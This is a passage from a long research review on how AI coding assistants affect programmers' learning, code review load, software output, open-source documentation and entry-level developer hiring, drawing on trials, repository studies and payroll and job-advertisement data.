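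Each possibility also calls for a different test. To detect a failure to learn, researchers can teach people something new with or without AI and then test everyone unaided. To detect a loss of skill, they need to test people before they start delegating and again much later, and compare them with a group that keeps practising. If the problem is only performance on the day, scores should recover after a short spell of unaided work.

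### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers who use AI fail to learn. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran, and to write code that retrieved records and handled any that were missing.

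Half the participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. They knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had also told them to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee of $150.

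Anthropic, which ran the trial, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the hand-coding group 67%. Its article also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap equals 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores followed a bell curve, the average hand-coder would have beaten about 77% of the AI group.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average than the group coding by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four people coding by hand ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it, so the averages may understate the time AI saved.

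Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The hand-coding group also scored higher at every level of experience. So experienced programmers, as well as beginners, may learn less about an unfamiliar library if they use AI.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants who coded by hand had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. If so, using AI removes the practice that would later help developers verify the code it writes.

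### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
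| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Weighted by the number of people, quiz scores averaged 33% for the three low-scoring patterns and 69% for the three high-scoring ones. So half of the AI group did about as well on the quiz as the people who coded by hand, and took slightly less time. Four people who had the AI check their code rather than write it were the slowest and learned the least.

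Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the differences in scores between these patterns may partly reflect differences between the people. Someone curious enough to ask how Trio works might also have scored well coding by hand. But that can't explain the gap between the AI group and the hand-coders, because the study assigned people to the two groups at random. Some people in the AI group must have learned less than they would have by hand, most likely those who delegated.

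Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants assigned to code by hand used AI anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and checked compliance with screen recordings. The participants were online workers paid a flat fee, which gave them a reason to hurry, so their cheating is weaker evidence of dependence than the refusals in METR's trial.

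Some participants spent several minutes composing a single question, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that this effort helped them learn. They expect current agents to reduce learning further because agents require less effort from users than a chat window does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of students with coding agents, found that the agents raised productivity but harmed understanding.

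### Students who remembered less of their own code

A quiz given a few minutes after a task doesn't measure what people will remember later. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested computer science students at UNSW Sydney immediately after a task and again 48 hours later. The students had 30 minutes for three short C programming problems, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features removed. The analysis covers 55 students.

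| Average result | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Time spent | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

Both groups forgot very little over the two days, and the difference in forgetting was not significant. The ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with. Answering the same questions straight after the task may have helped the students remember the material, so students who take no quiz could forget faster.

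The recall test covered both general programming concepts and details of the student's own solution. For one question, students had to recall a line of the code they had submitted. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the web-search group could do this accurately, compared with only 48% of the ChatGPT group. Students who paste in a solution will remember less of its wording, but may still be able to write a similar program. The lower recall scores are therefore weaker evidence about programming skill than the errors that Shen and Tamkin's participants missed.

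Time is another possible explanation. The ChatGPT group spent about a third less time on the problems, and might have caught up by studying the solutions for the eight minutes they saved. Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of time from that of depth of engagement. The distinction hardly matters to a student in a hurry, but a teacher could require the extra study. As the problems became harder, mental effort rose less with ChatGPT, which may help explain why people like using AI even when it saves little time.

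Other studies of students found no loss of learning. Bergh and Vassar cite an early experiment in which AI improved beginners' Python code without significantly changing what they retained, immediately or a week later. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes research in which students using AI scored better but learned the same amount, and favours tutors that give hints over unrestricted chatbots.

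Evidence from outside programming suggests that AI can teach when learners still do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a trial with about a thousand school pupils in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided mathematics exam by 17%. It also cites a trial in which 968 participants practised empathic communication themselves while AI assessed and guided them, and improved by nearly a standard deviation on most measures.

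### Worse on the day

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) shows that using AI can quickly reduce unaided performance. In one of its experiments, 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with AI. All had solved at least one simple fraction problem unaided beforehand. AI helped while it was available, but once it was removed, those who had used it solved fewer problems than the control group.

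Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, because hardly anyone forgets how to handle fractions within a single session. The AI users may have become less willing to persist. They also skipped more problems, although that difference was not statistically significant overall. Alternatively, the control group may have gained more practice. A second test the next day, after everyone had done some unaided practice, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

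*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask for AI help. Afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The researchers randomised only the cost of the help, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for it.

### Losing a skill once held

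Models of skill erosion need different evidence. In Lambiotte's model, skill declines and recovers at set rates as people delegate and then stop. Neither Shen and Tamkin nor Bergh and Vassar measured these rates, because their participants were learning something new. None of the trials described so far tested experienced developers coding by hand, had them delegate for months, and then tested them again.

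The closest comparison comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopy at several centres, in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. These doctors already had the skill, so the decline could reflect a loss of it. But the study was not randomised, and other changes between the two periods could have contributed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites an experiment that found no later decline in skill after AI assistance.

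The learning trials call into question Lambiotte's assumption that people learn nothing while they use AI. Shen and Tamkin's participants who asked for explanations did about as well as the hand-coders. By the rough formula for Lambiotte's base case, if AI users learned half as fast as people working unaided, a dependent population would recover once the benefit of AI fell below 0.52, rather than 0.29, so dependence would be easier to reverse.

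Researchers could measure skill loss and recovery directly with a randomized trial. They would test experienced developers, randomly assign some to delegate to AI for several months while others kept up regular unaided work, and then test everyone again. A further test after a few weeks of unaided work would show how quickly any lost skill returned. Refusals would be a problem, as they were for METR. Developers who suspected they could no longer manage without AI would be the most likely to decline, so the trial would probably underestimate the loss.

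### From individuals to a population

A trial can correctly measure the benefit to each user and still miss a loss to the group. In Koren and colleagues' model of open-source software, using AI leaves a person 49% better off than going without it, and this benefit is the same before and after mass adoption makes everyone worse off. A randomised trial would therefore find the same benefit both times, because its two groups depend on the same shrinking stock of packages.

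METR recorded how long developers took to finish their own tasks, so its result excludes effects on other people's time. It would not include an afternoon that a maintainer later lost to AI-assisted code, or one saved by better tests or documentation. Researchers could capture some of these effects by randomising whole teams, but they would still miss harm to shared packages or to the supply of trained developers.

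A profession can also lose skill because newcomers learn less, even if no individual loses any. Suppose that 5% of developers retire each year and that their replacements reach only three quarters of the skill of those who leave, which is roughly the ratio of the two quiz averages in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Average skill would then fall by about 10% in ten years and eventually by a quarter. But the trial tested developers after only an hour with an unfamiliar library, so its results don't establish whether newcomers would still be behind after years of work, or whether employers would notice the difference and pay for better training.

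## Usage and repository data on adoption, output and review

Company logs and public code repositories cover thousands of developers over months or years and capture some of the wider effects that individual trials miss. But these developers mostly chose whether and when to use AI, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### Adoption among coworkers

Early in 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* tracked which engineers first used it in each week from January to April, excluding those with access to the rival Claude Code. An engineer's odds of trying the tool were 54% higher if at least a quarter of their regular code reviewers had used it in the previous two weeks than if none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's manager had used it, and 216% higher if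 more than a quarter of the engineers under that manager's own manager had.

The 54% and 216% figures refer to odds, not probabilities. If 5% of engineers with no such coworkers tried the tool in a given week, the 54% figure would correspond to 7.5% trying it, and the 216% figure to about 14%.

Henley concludes that coworkers' AI habits are contagious, which may be true, but the same pattern could appear if nobody influenced anybody. Two engineers who review each other's code probably work on the same product in the same language. If a new version of the agent handles that language well, both may try it within two weeks. The study compares engineers in the same week and the same broad division, which controls for company-wide enthusiasm but not for the circumstances of a particular team. The association was also strongest for the wider group, although engineers see their reviewers' work more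 directly. A shared boss or type of project might explain that better than imitation does.

Microsoft could have tested whether peer influence or similarity between coworkers explains the pattern by giving randomly chosen engineers early access and tracking whether their coworkers then adopted the tools. The difference matters because in Granovetter's threshold model, one adopter can set off a chain of adoption, and one person who holds back can stop it. If similarity explains the pattern, most engineers would have adopted anyway, so there is no chain to interrupt.

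Coworkers had less influence on whether people kept using the tool than on whether they tried it. A manager's use raised the odds of continued use, defined as using the agent on at least five of the first 14 days, by only 22%. Engineers who already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they could go back to a familiar tool.

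### From written code to shipped software

Microsoft's adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents, according to the study's estimate. Further steps remain between a merged change and a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools and measured their output at each stage from typing code to releasing it. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

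The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
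| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

A developer with all three kinds of tool makes 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, about a sixth of the increase in commits. Enthusiasm at the time of adoption probably explains little of the rise in commits, since developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, made only 23% more commits in the long run.

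Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human work. With the values they estimated, and with everything measured as a multiple of its level before AI, the output of a stage is

(0.75 × *X*^(−3) + 0.25 × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

where *X* is what arrives from the previous stage and *H* is the human work done at this one. If *X* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 43%. If *X* grows without limit, output rises by 59% at most. After several such stages, very little of even an enormous increase in code is left.

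Starting from the 228% rise in lines with autocomplete, the formula gives gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the next five stages, close to the measured gains. This is weak support for the model, because Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to fit those same five measurements. The model's failure with agents that work alongside the developer is more informative. It predicts only about a third of their measured gains in files, commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues infer that these agents also do some of the work at those later stages, which would move the bottleneck further along.

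Review is an obvious candidate for that bottleneck. After a pull request is opened, somebody has to review, merge and test the change and decide to publish it, and over these steps a 2.5-fold increase in pull requests becomes a 1.3-fold increase in releases. However, the data don't separate review from the other steps. The steepest drop comes earlier, between lines of code and commits, before anyone else has seen the code, and part of it may only mean that AI writes longer code. Releases are also a crude measure, because a project that publishes every month can put twice as many features into each release without publishing more often.

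Faster review would not increase demand for new software. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before coding agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%.

### More changes than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) directly examines code review at one software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month, and He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1. The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only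 1.5-fold.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%.

Human reviewers did more work even as the share of pull requests they covered fell. Total volume tripled, and people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

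AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of revision, but a study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

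Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Compared with the time before AI-written code, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. In addition, 62% agreed that review now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed. Defect counts would not show this loss. One interviewee described being a conduit to the author's AI. In Ide's model, juniors learn less when they work with weaker mentors, but these responses suggest they may learn less even when their mentors stay the same.

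In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by the time they spent on them. Running the code ranked about one place higher when AI had written the change. That is a sensible response to code that can look right and still be wrong, but running code takes longer than reading it.

### Changes that no person reviewed

Figures on human review in open-source projects conflict. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that agents wrote for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI, and 16% had some human involvement. Maintainers may have read some of the pull requests with no recorded human involvement without commenting.

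*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked only merged changes over time. The share of agent-written changes merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. On that evidence, maintainers were careless with agent-written changes at first but became more careful.

Agarwal and colleagues find that agent-written pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. In 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change. Counting the developer as the author seems better for judging harm to others, because the person who delegated the task gains from merging it quickly.

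A few very prolific contributors may also drive the averages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, the review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for others, but found no gap after weighting the data by contributor. Fewer than 30% of pull requests from contributors with exceptionally high volumes received a review from another person. A project may therefore review most contributors' work as usual and still lose track of what its most prolific contributors are adding.

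### Defects and security flaws

Quality did not obviously fall with less human review at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These measures would reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but not a flaw that goes unnoticed for two years or code that works but that nobody can safely change.

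Other research has found signs of slower damage. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems detected by automated code analysis were still in the latest version of the project. It also cites evidence that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that when they do, it is more often to correct the code than to adapt it to new needs.

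Estimates of security flaws in AI-generated code vary with the method. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of samples failed security tests, with no improvement in newer and larger models, and another that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same mistakes. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared AI-generated code with human-written code and found the widest gap in Java, where one model's code contained 17,533 cases of leftover debugging code, compared with 1,948 in the human-written code. Debugging code can expose a program's inner workings, but it is easy to find automatically, so a team with even basic checks would remove most of it before users were at risk.

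### Flaws that AI found and people had missed

The best evidence that machines can take over some verification comes from old, well-inspected software. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. Some of the flaws were decades old, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. Human experts and automated tools had been searching that code for years. The developers wrote, in an announcement quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, that they had found no kind of vulnerability that people can spot and the model can't.

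Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that only months earlier, open-source projects knew AI security reports mainly as unwanted slop. The reports became useful partly because newer agents write and run a test that triggers the suspected bug before they report it, so maintainers receive a demonstration of the bug. Mozilla plans to run the same checks on all new code before it enters the browser.

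Daniel Stenberg, the curl maintainer who had complained about worthless AI reports, had a similar experience. His blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes the vulnerability and about twenty well-explained bugs, with barely any false positives. Earlier AI tools had led to even more fixes in curl because there were still easier bugs to find.

Someone still has to sort the bug findings that AI tools produce. In a pilot that Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. If they had sent the raw findings, the projects' maintainers would have had to sort and check them.

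A search of an old codebase succeeds if it finds 271 flaws, however many it misses, but a reviewer of a new change has to catch the flaw in that change. Shen and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the AI reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches. They rejected correct ones in about 9% of reviews.

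Those acceptance rates apply only to wrong patches that had passed the ordinary tests, which had already caught easier mistakes. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Shen and colleagues also had no human reviewers for comparison. Even a weak reviewer can be worth having when each review costs about nine cents, as the largest model's did. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 17% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Rejecting 55% of those wrong patches would leave about eight for every hundred that passed.

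In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of developers said AI review had improved the quality of their reviewing, and 4% said it had made it worse. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't, most likely because overwhelmed people are the first to try it.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that, at any given time, bot-written changes reviewed by GitHub's Copilot were 21.5% less likely to be merged than those it hadn't reviewed, while human-written changes were 4.2% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed them.

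### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

A second check is most useful when it fails on different code from the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family don't meet this condition, because they share training data and design. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of flaws, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

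*m*² + ρ × *m*(1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss half the flaws in a code change and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), a quarter of the flaws get past both. If ρ is 0.5, 37.5% get past both, and if ρ is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in December 2026 GitHub added a Copilot option that puts eight AI reviewers on one change. Eight reviewers that each miss half the flaws would together miss 0.4% of them if their misses were independent, and half if their misses were identical.

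The correlation between AI reviewers' misses on real code is unknown. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that a Claude model had generated. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by a different developer's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the outside model, so its advantage may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from diversity. Song also discarded one run because its records might not have been genuine model output, and could not verify the other same-model runs.

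Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If errors in code review are correlated like those on these mostly multiple-choice tests, buying an AI reviewer from a different company won't make the review fully independent, and the problem may grow as models improve.

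However, models can often identify flaws in code they have just written if someone asks. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code with proven vulnerabilities and asked them to look for security problems. The models flagged 70 as vulnerable. But every sample was vulnerable, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% said their organisations have coding agents review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). A company that sells AI review paid for the survey. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that its data do not identify the models or the true defects, so records of public projects can't yet show how many defects such self-review misses.

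When the AI that writes code and the AI that reviews it share a blind spot, both can miss the same error, yet the team reasonably trusts the code more because it has two approvals. If the writer misread the request and the reviewer sees only the code, neither can detect that a working program does the wrong thing. Tests written by the same model may contain the same misunderstanding. A requirement or test that a person wrote independently gives the AI reviewer something to compare the code with.

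The damage also spreads beyond the team. Human reviewers miss many mistakes, as Firefox shows, but reviewers at different companies presumably miss somewhat different ones. If thousands of companies use the same two or three models to write and check their code, an attacker who finds one mistake that the models overlook can look for it in all of those companies' code. No company has much reason to use a less common reviewer for the sake of the others.

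Machine verification can reduce the harm from unchecked code and still deepen collective dependence. A team with an excellent AI reviewer may ship safer software than before while its members gradually stop reading one another's work. Newman and colleagues' respondents were divided on whether this was happening, with 43% saying review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreeing.

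### Stack Overflow and Tailwind

When developers ask an AI in private, others with the same problem can't see the questions and answers. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs measured how ChatGPT affected activity on Stack Overflow, the main public question-and-answer site for programmers. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites.

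Experienced Stack Overflow users cut back on posting about as much as new ones, and the votes that posts received changed little, so the lost posts were not just beginners' questions or duplicates. By the end of 2025, users were asking a few thousand questions a month, compared with around 200,000 at the site's peak in 2014. That fall can't all be attributed to AI, because the decline began years before ChatGPT and many users had complained about strict moderation.

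The 25% figure supports one step in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, in which people who get good private advice contribute less to public knowledge. It doesn't establish that programmers now know less. Old answers remain online, and AI models were trained on them. Gaps in public knowledge are more likely to appear with new libraries, which have no old answers.

Downloads of the styling package Tailwind more than doubled in 2025. But its creator, Adam Wathan, said in January 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, and that the company had laid off three quarters of its engineering team. The company gives the package away and sells ready-made designs, which developers mostly discovered while reading the documentation. Koren and colleagues' model of open source predicts this loss when agents read the documentation in developers'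 place.

The drop in documentation visits may not fully explain the drop in revenue, which was about twice as large. Agents can also produce the kind of design that Tailwind sells, so even developers who read the documentation have less reason to buy, and bringing readers back would not change that. Whatever the cause, people who use only the free package lose nothing until its maintenance suffers.

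## Employment and enrolment data on new developers

A company whose developers have lost the habit of reading code can still hire someone who reads it well, as long as other companies train such people. If most companies leave that training to others, experienced developers will become scarce some years later.

### Who pays to train a junior

In an invented example, a firm pays a junior $80,000 in the first year. Senior developers spend $30,000 worth of time teaching, and the junior's work is worth $70,000, so training costs the firm $40,000. Over the next three years, a developer who stays produces $60,000 more than they are paid. If one in four leaves for a rival as soon as the training ends, the firm gets back an average of $45,000 per junior, for a net gain of $5,000.

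Then a coding agent takes over some of the routine work, and the junior's first-year output is worth only $60,000. Training now costs $50,000, so the firm loses $5,000 per junior and stops hiring them. But a trained developer still produces a surplus of $60,000 wherever they work, so training would leave employers and developers $10,000 better off in total. A rival that trains nobody and hires the people who leave is a free rider in Olson's sense.

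Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, calls the loss of such routine work a cut in the training subsidy. In the example, the junior could offset the cut by accepting $5,000 less in the first year, unless pay is already at a floor, as in Ide's model.

If agents improved until the junior's first-year output was worth only $45,000, training would cost $65,000, more than it yields even when nobody leaves. Hiring fewer juniors would then be efficient. It could also be efficient if firms correctly expected agents to make trained developers less valuable within a few years. The number of junior jobs would fall in the same way in all these cases.

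Free riding can lead to more free riding. As fewer firms train juniors, rivals may bid more for developers who are already trained. If 40% of juniors left after training, the firm would lose money even at the original cost of $40,000. However, scarcity also makes trained developers more expensive to hire, which gives firms a reason to train their own.

NPower (2026), a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs, reports that employers want early-career staff who already have two to three years of experience, which means each of these employers is relying on someone else to provide that experience.

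### Payroll records

The most detailed records on young workers come from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect, and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

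Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the less exposed occupations it grew by about 10%. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

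The 19% covers many occupations, including customer service. According to a newsletter by Sivan, an earlier version of the study found that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025. The 20% is a before-and-after change with no comparison group.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. After 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this likelihood fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. The training example predicts this, because a firm that stops hiring trainees has good reason to keep those it has already trained. The same pattern would appear if firms needed fewer beginners.

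Two further results suggest that AI contributed to the decline. Using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand over whole tasks, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly use Claude to help with their own work. The decline was also steepest in the states with the most Claude use per worker, where young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%. However, these states probably differ in other ways too, such as having more technology firms, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call all their results descriptive rather than causal.

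### Job advertisements

A December 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and the nonprofit Girls Who Code looked at developers specifically. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*, reports these changes in US job advertisements:

| Advertisements for software developers | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
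| Share asking for two years of experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Share asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Median advertised pay, entry level | about $95,000 | about $114,000 |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 |

The number of advertisements for entry-level jobs has fallen by nearly 30% since ChatGPT's release, even though total employment of developers has grown since 2023. An increase in advertisements for senior jobs therefore cannot fully explain why the share for beginners fell.

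Job advertisements are a less reliable guide to hiring than payroll records. Employers can hire someone with less experience than they asked for, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they don't seriously intend to fill. Both sources still show fewer jobs for beginners and no similar loss for experienced staff.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covers white-collar work as a whole. RAISE US is a retraining nonprofit backed by about two dozen companies and philanthropies. According to the summary in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the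 rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that growth would otherwise have continued at its old pace for years. The report's evidence on beginners is more direct. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it barely changed. The decline in software was much larger, at 27% in four years, although measuring from an average gives a smaller figure than measuring from the starting level.

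### Over-hiring, interest rates and taxes

Technology firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and some later cut back. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made new projects more expensive to finance. Starting that year, a change to section 174 of the US tax code stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of software development. Any of these could have reduced junior hiring even without AI.

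To test whether interest rates explained the employment gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how strongly each occupation had reacted to past rate changes. The gap only narrowed from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms.

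To test the tax and over-hiring explanations, they removed technology firms and computer occupations from the data and found much the same gap. This is good evidence that something beyond the software industry is reducing young people's employment, but much weaker evidence about developers, because the test excludes them. Taxes and over-hiring could still account for a large part of the fall in junior developer jobs.

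The timing suggests that causes other than AI account for much of the early decline in hiring of new developers. By early 2023, job advertisements for developers with ten years of experience had overtaken those for beginners. This was only months after ChatGPT appeared and long before coding agents could do a junior developer's work. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier.

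Those explanations fit the later years less well. Across all occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose early in the pandemic by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and the fall continued while interest rates levelled off and then declined.

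### Education, remote work and the wider economy

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. In a larger sample of firms, the adjusted gap is 6 points, which could be due to chance. The data can't distinguish between two explanations for this reduction. Graduate occupations may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's disruption of schooling, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

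Remote work is another possible explanation. A study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this study, but the link remained when they applied a similar method to ADP's records. If remote work were the main cause, perhaps because juniors are harder to teach at a distance, they would still lose training, but changing how firms use AI would do little to restore it.

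National surveys show a smaller decline. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was about 13 points in ADP's records but 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey figure could be due to chance. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. Many developers work in those industries, so the disagreement is less of a problem for conclusions about developers than for conclusions about young workers generally.

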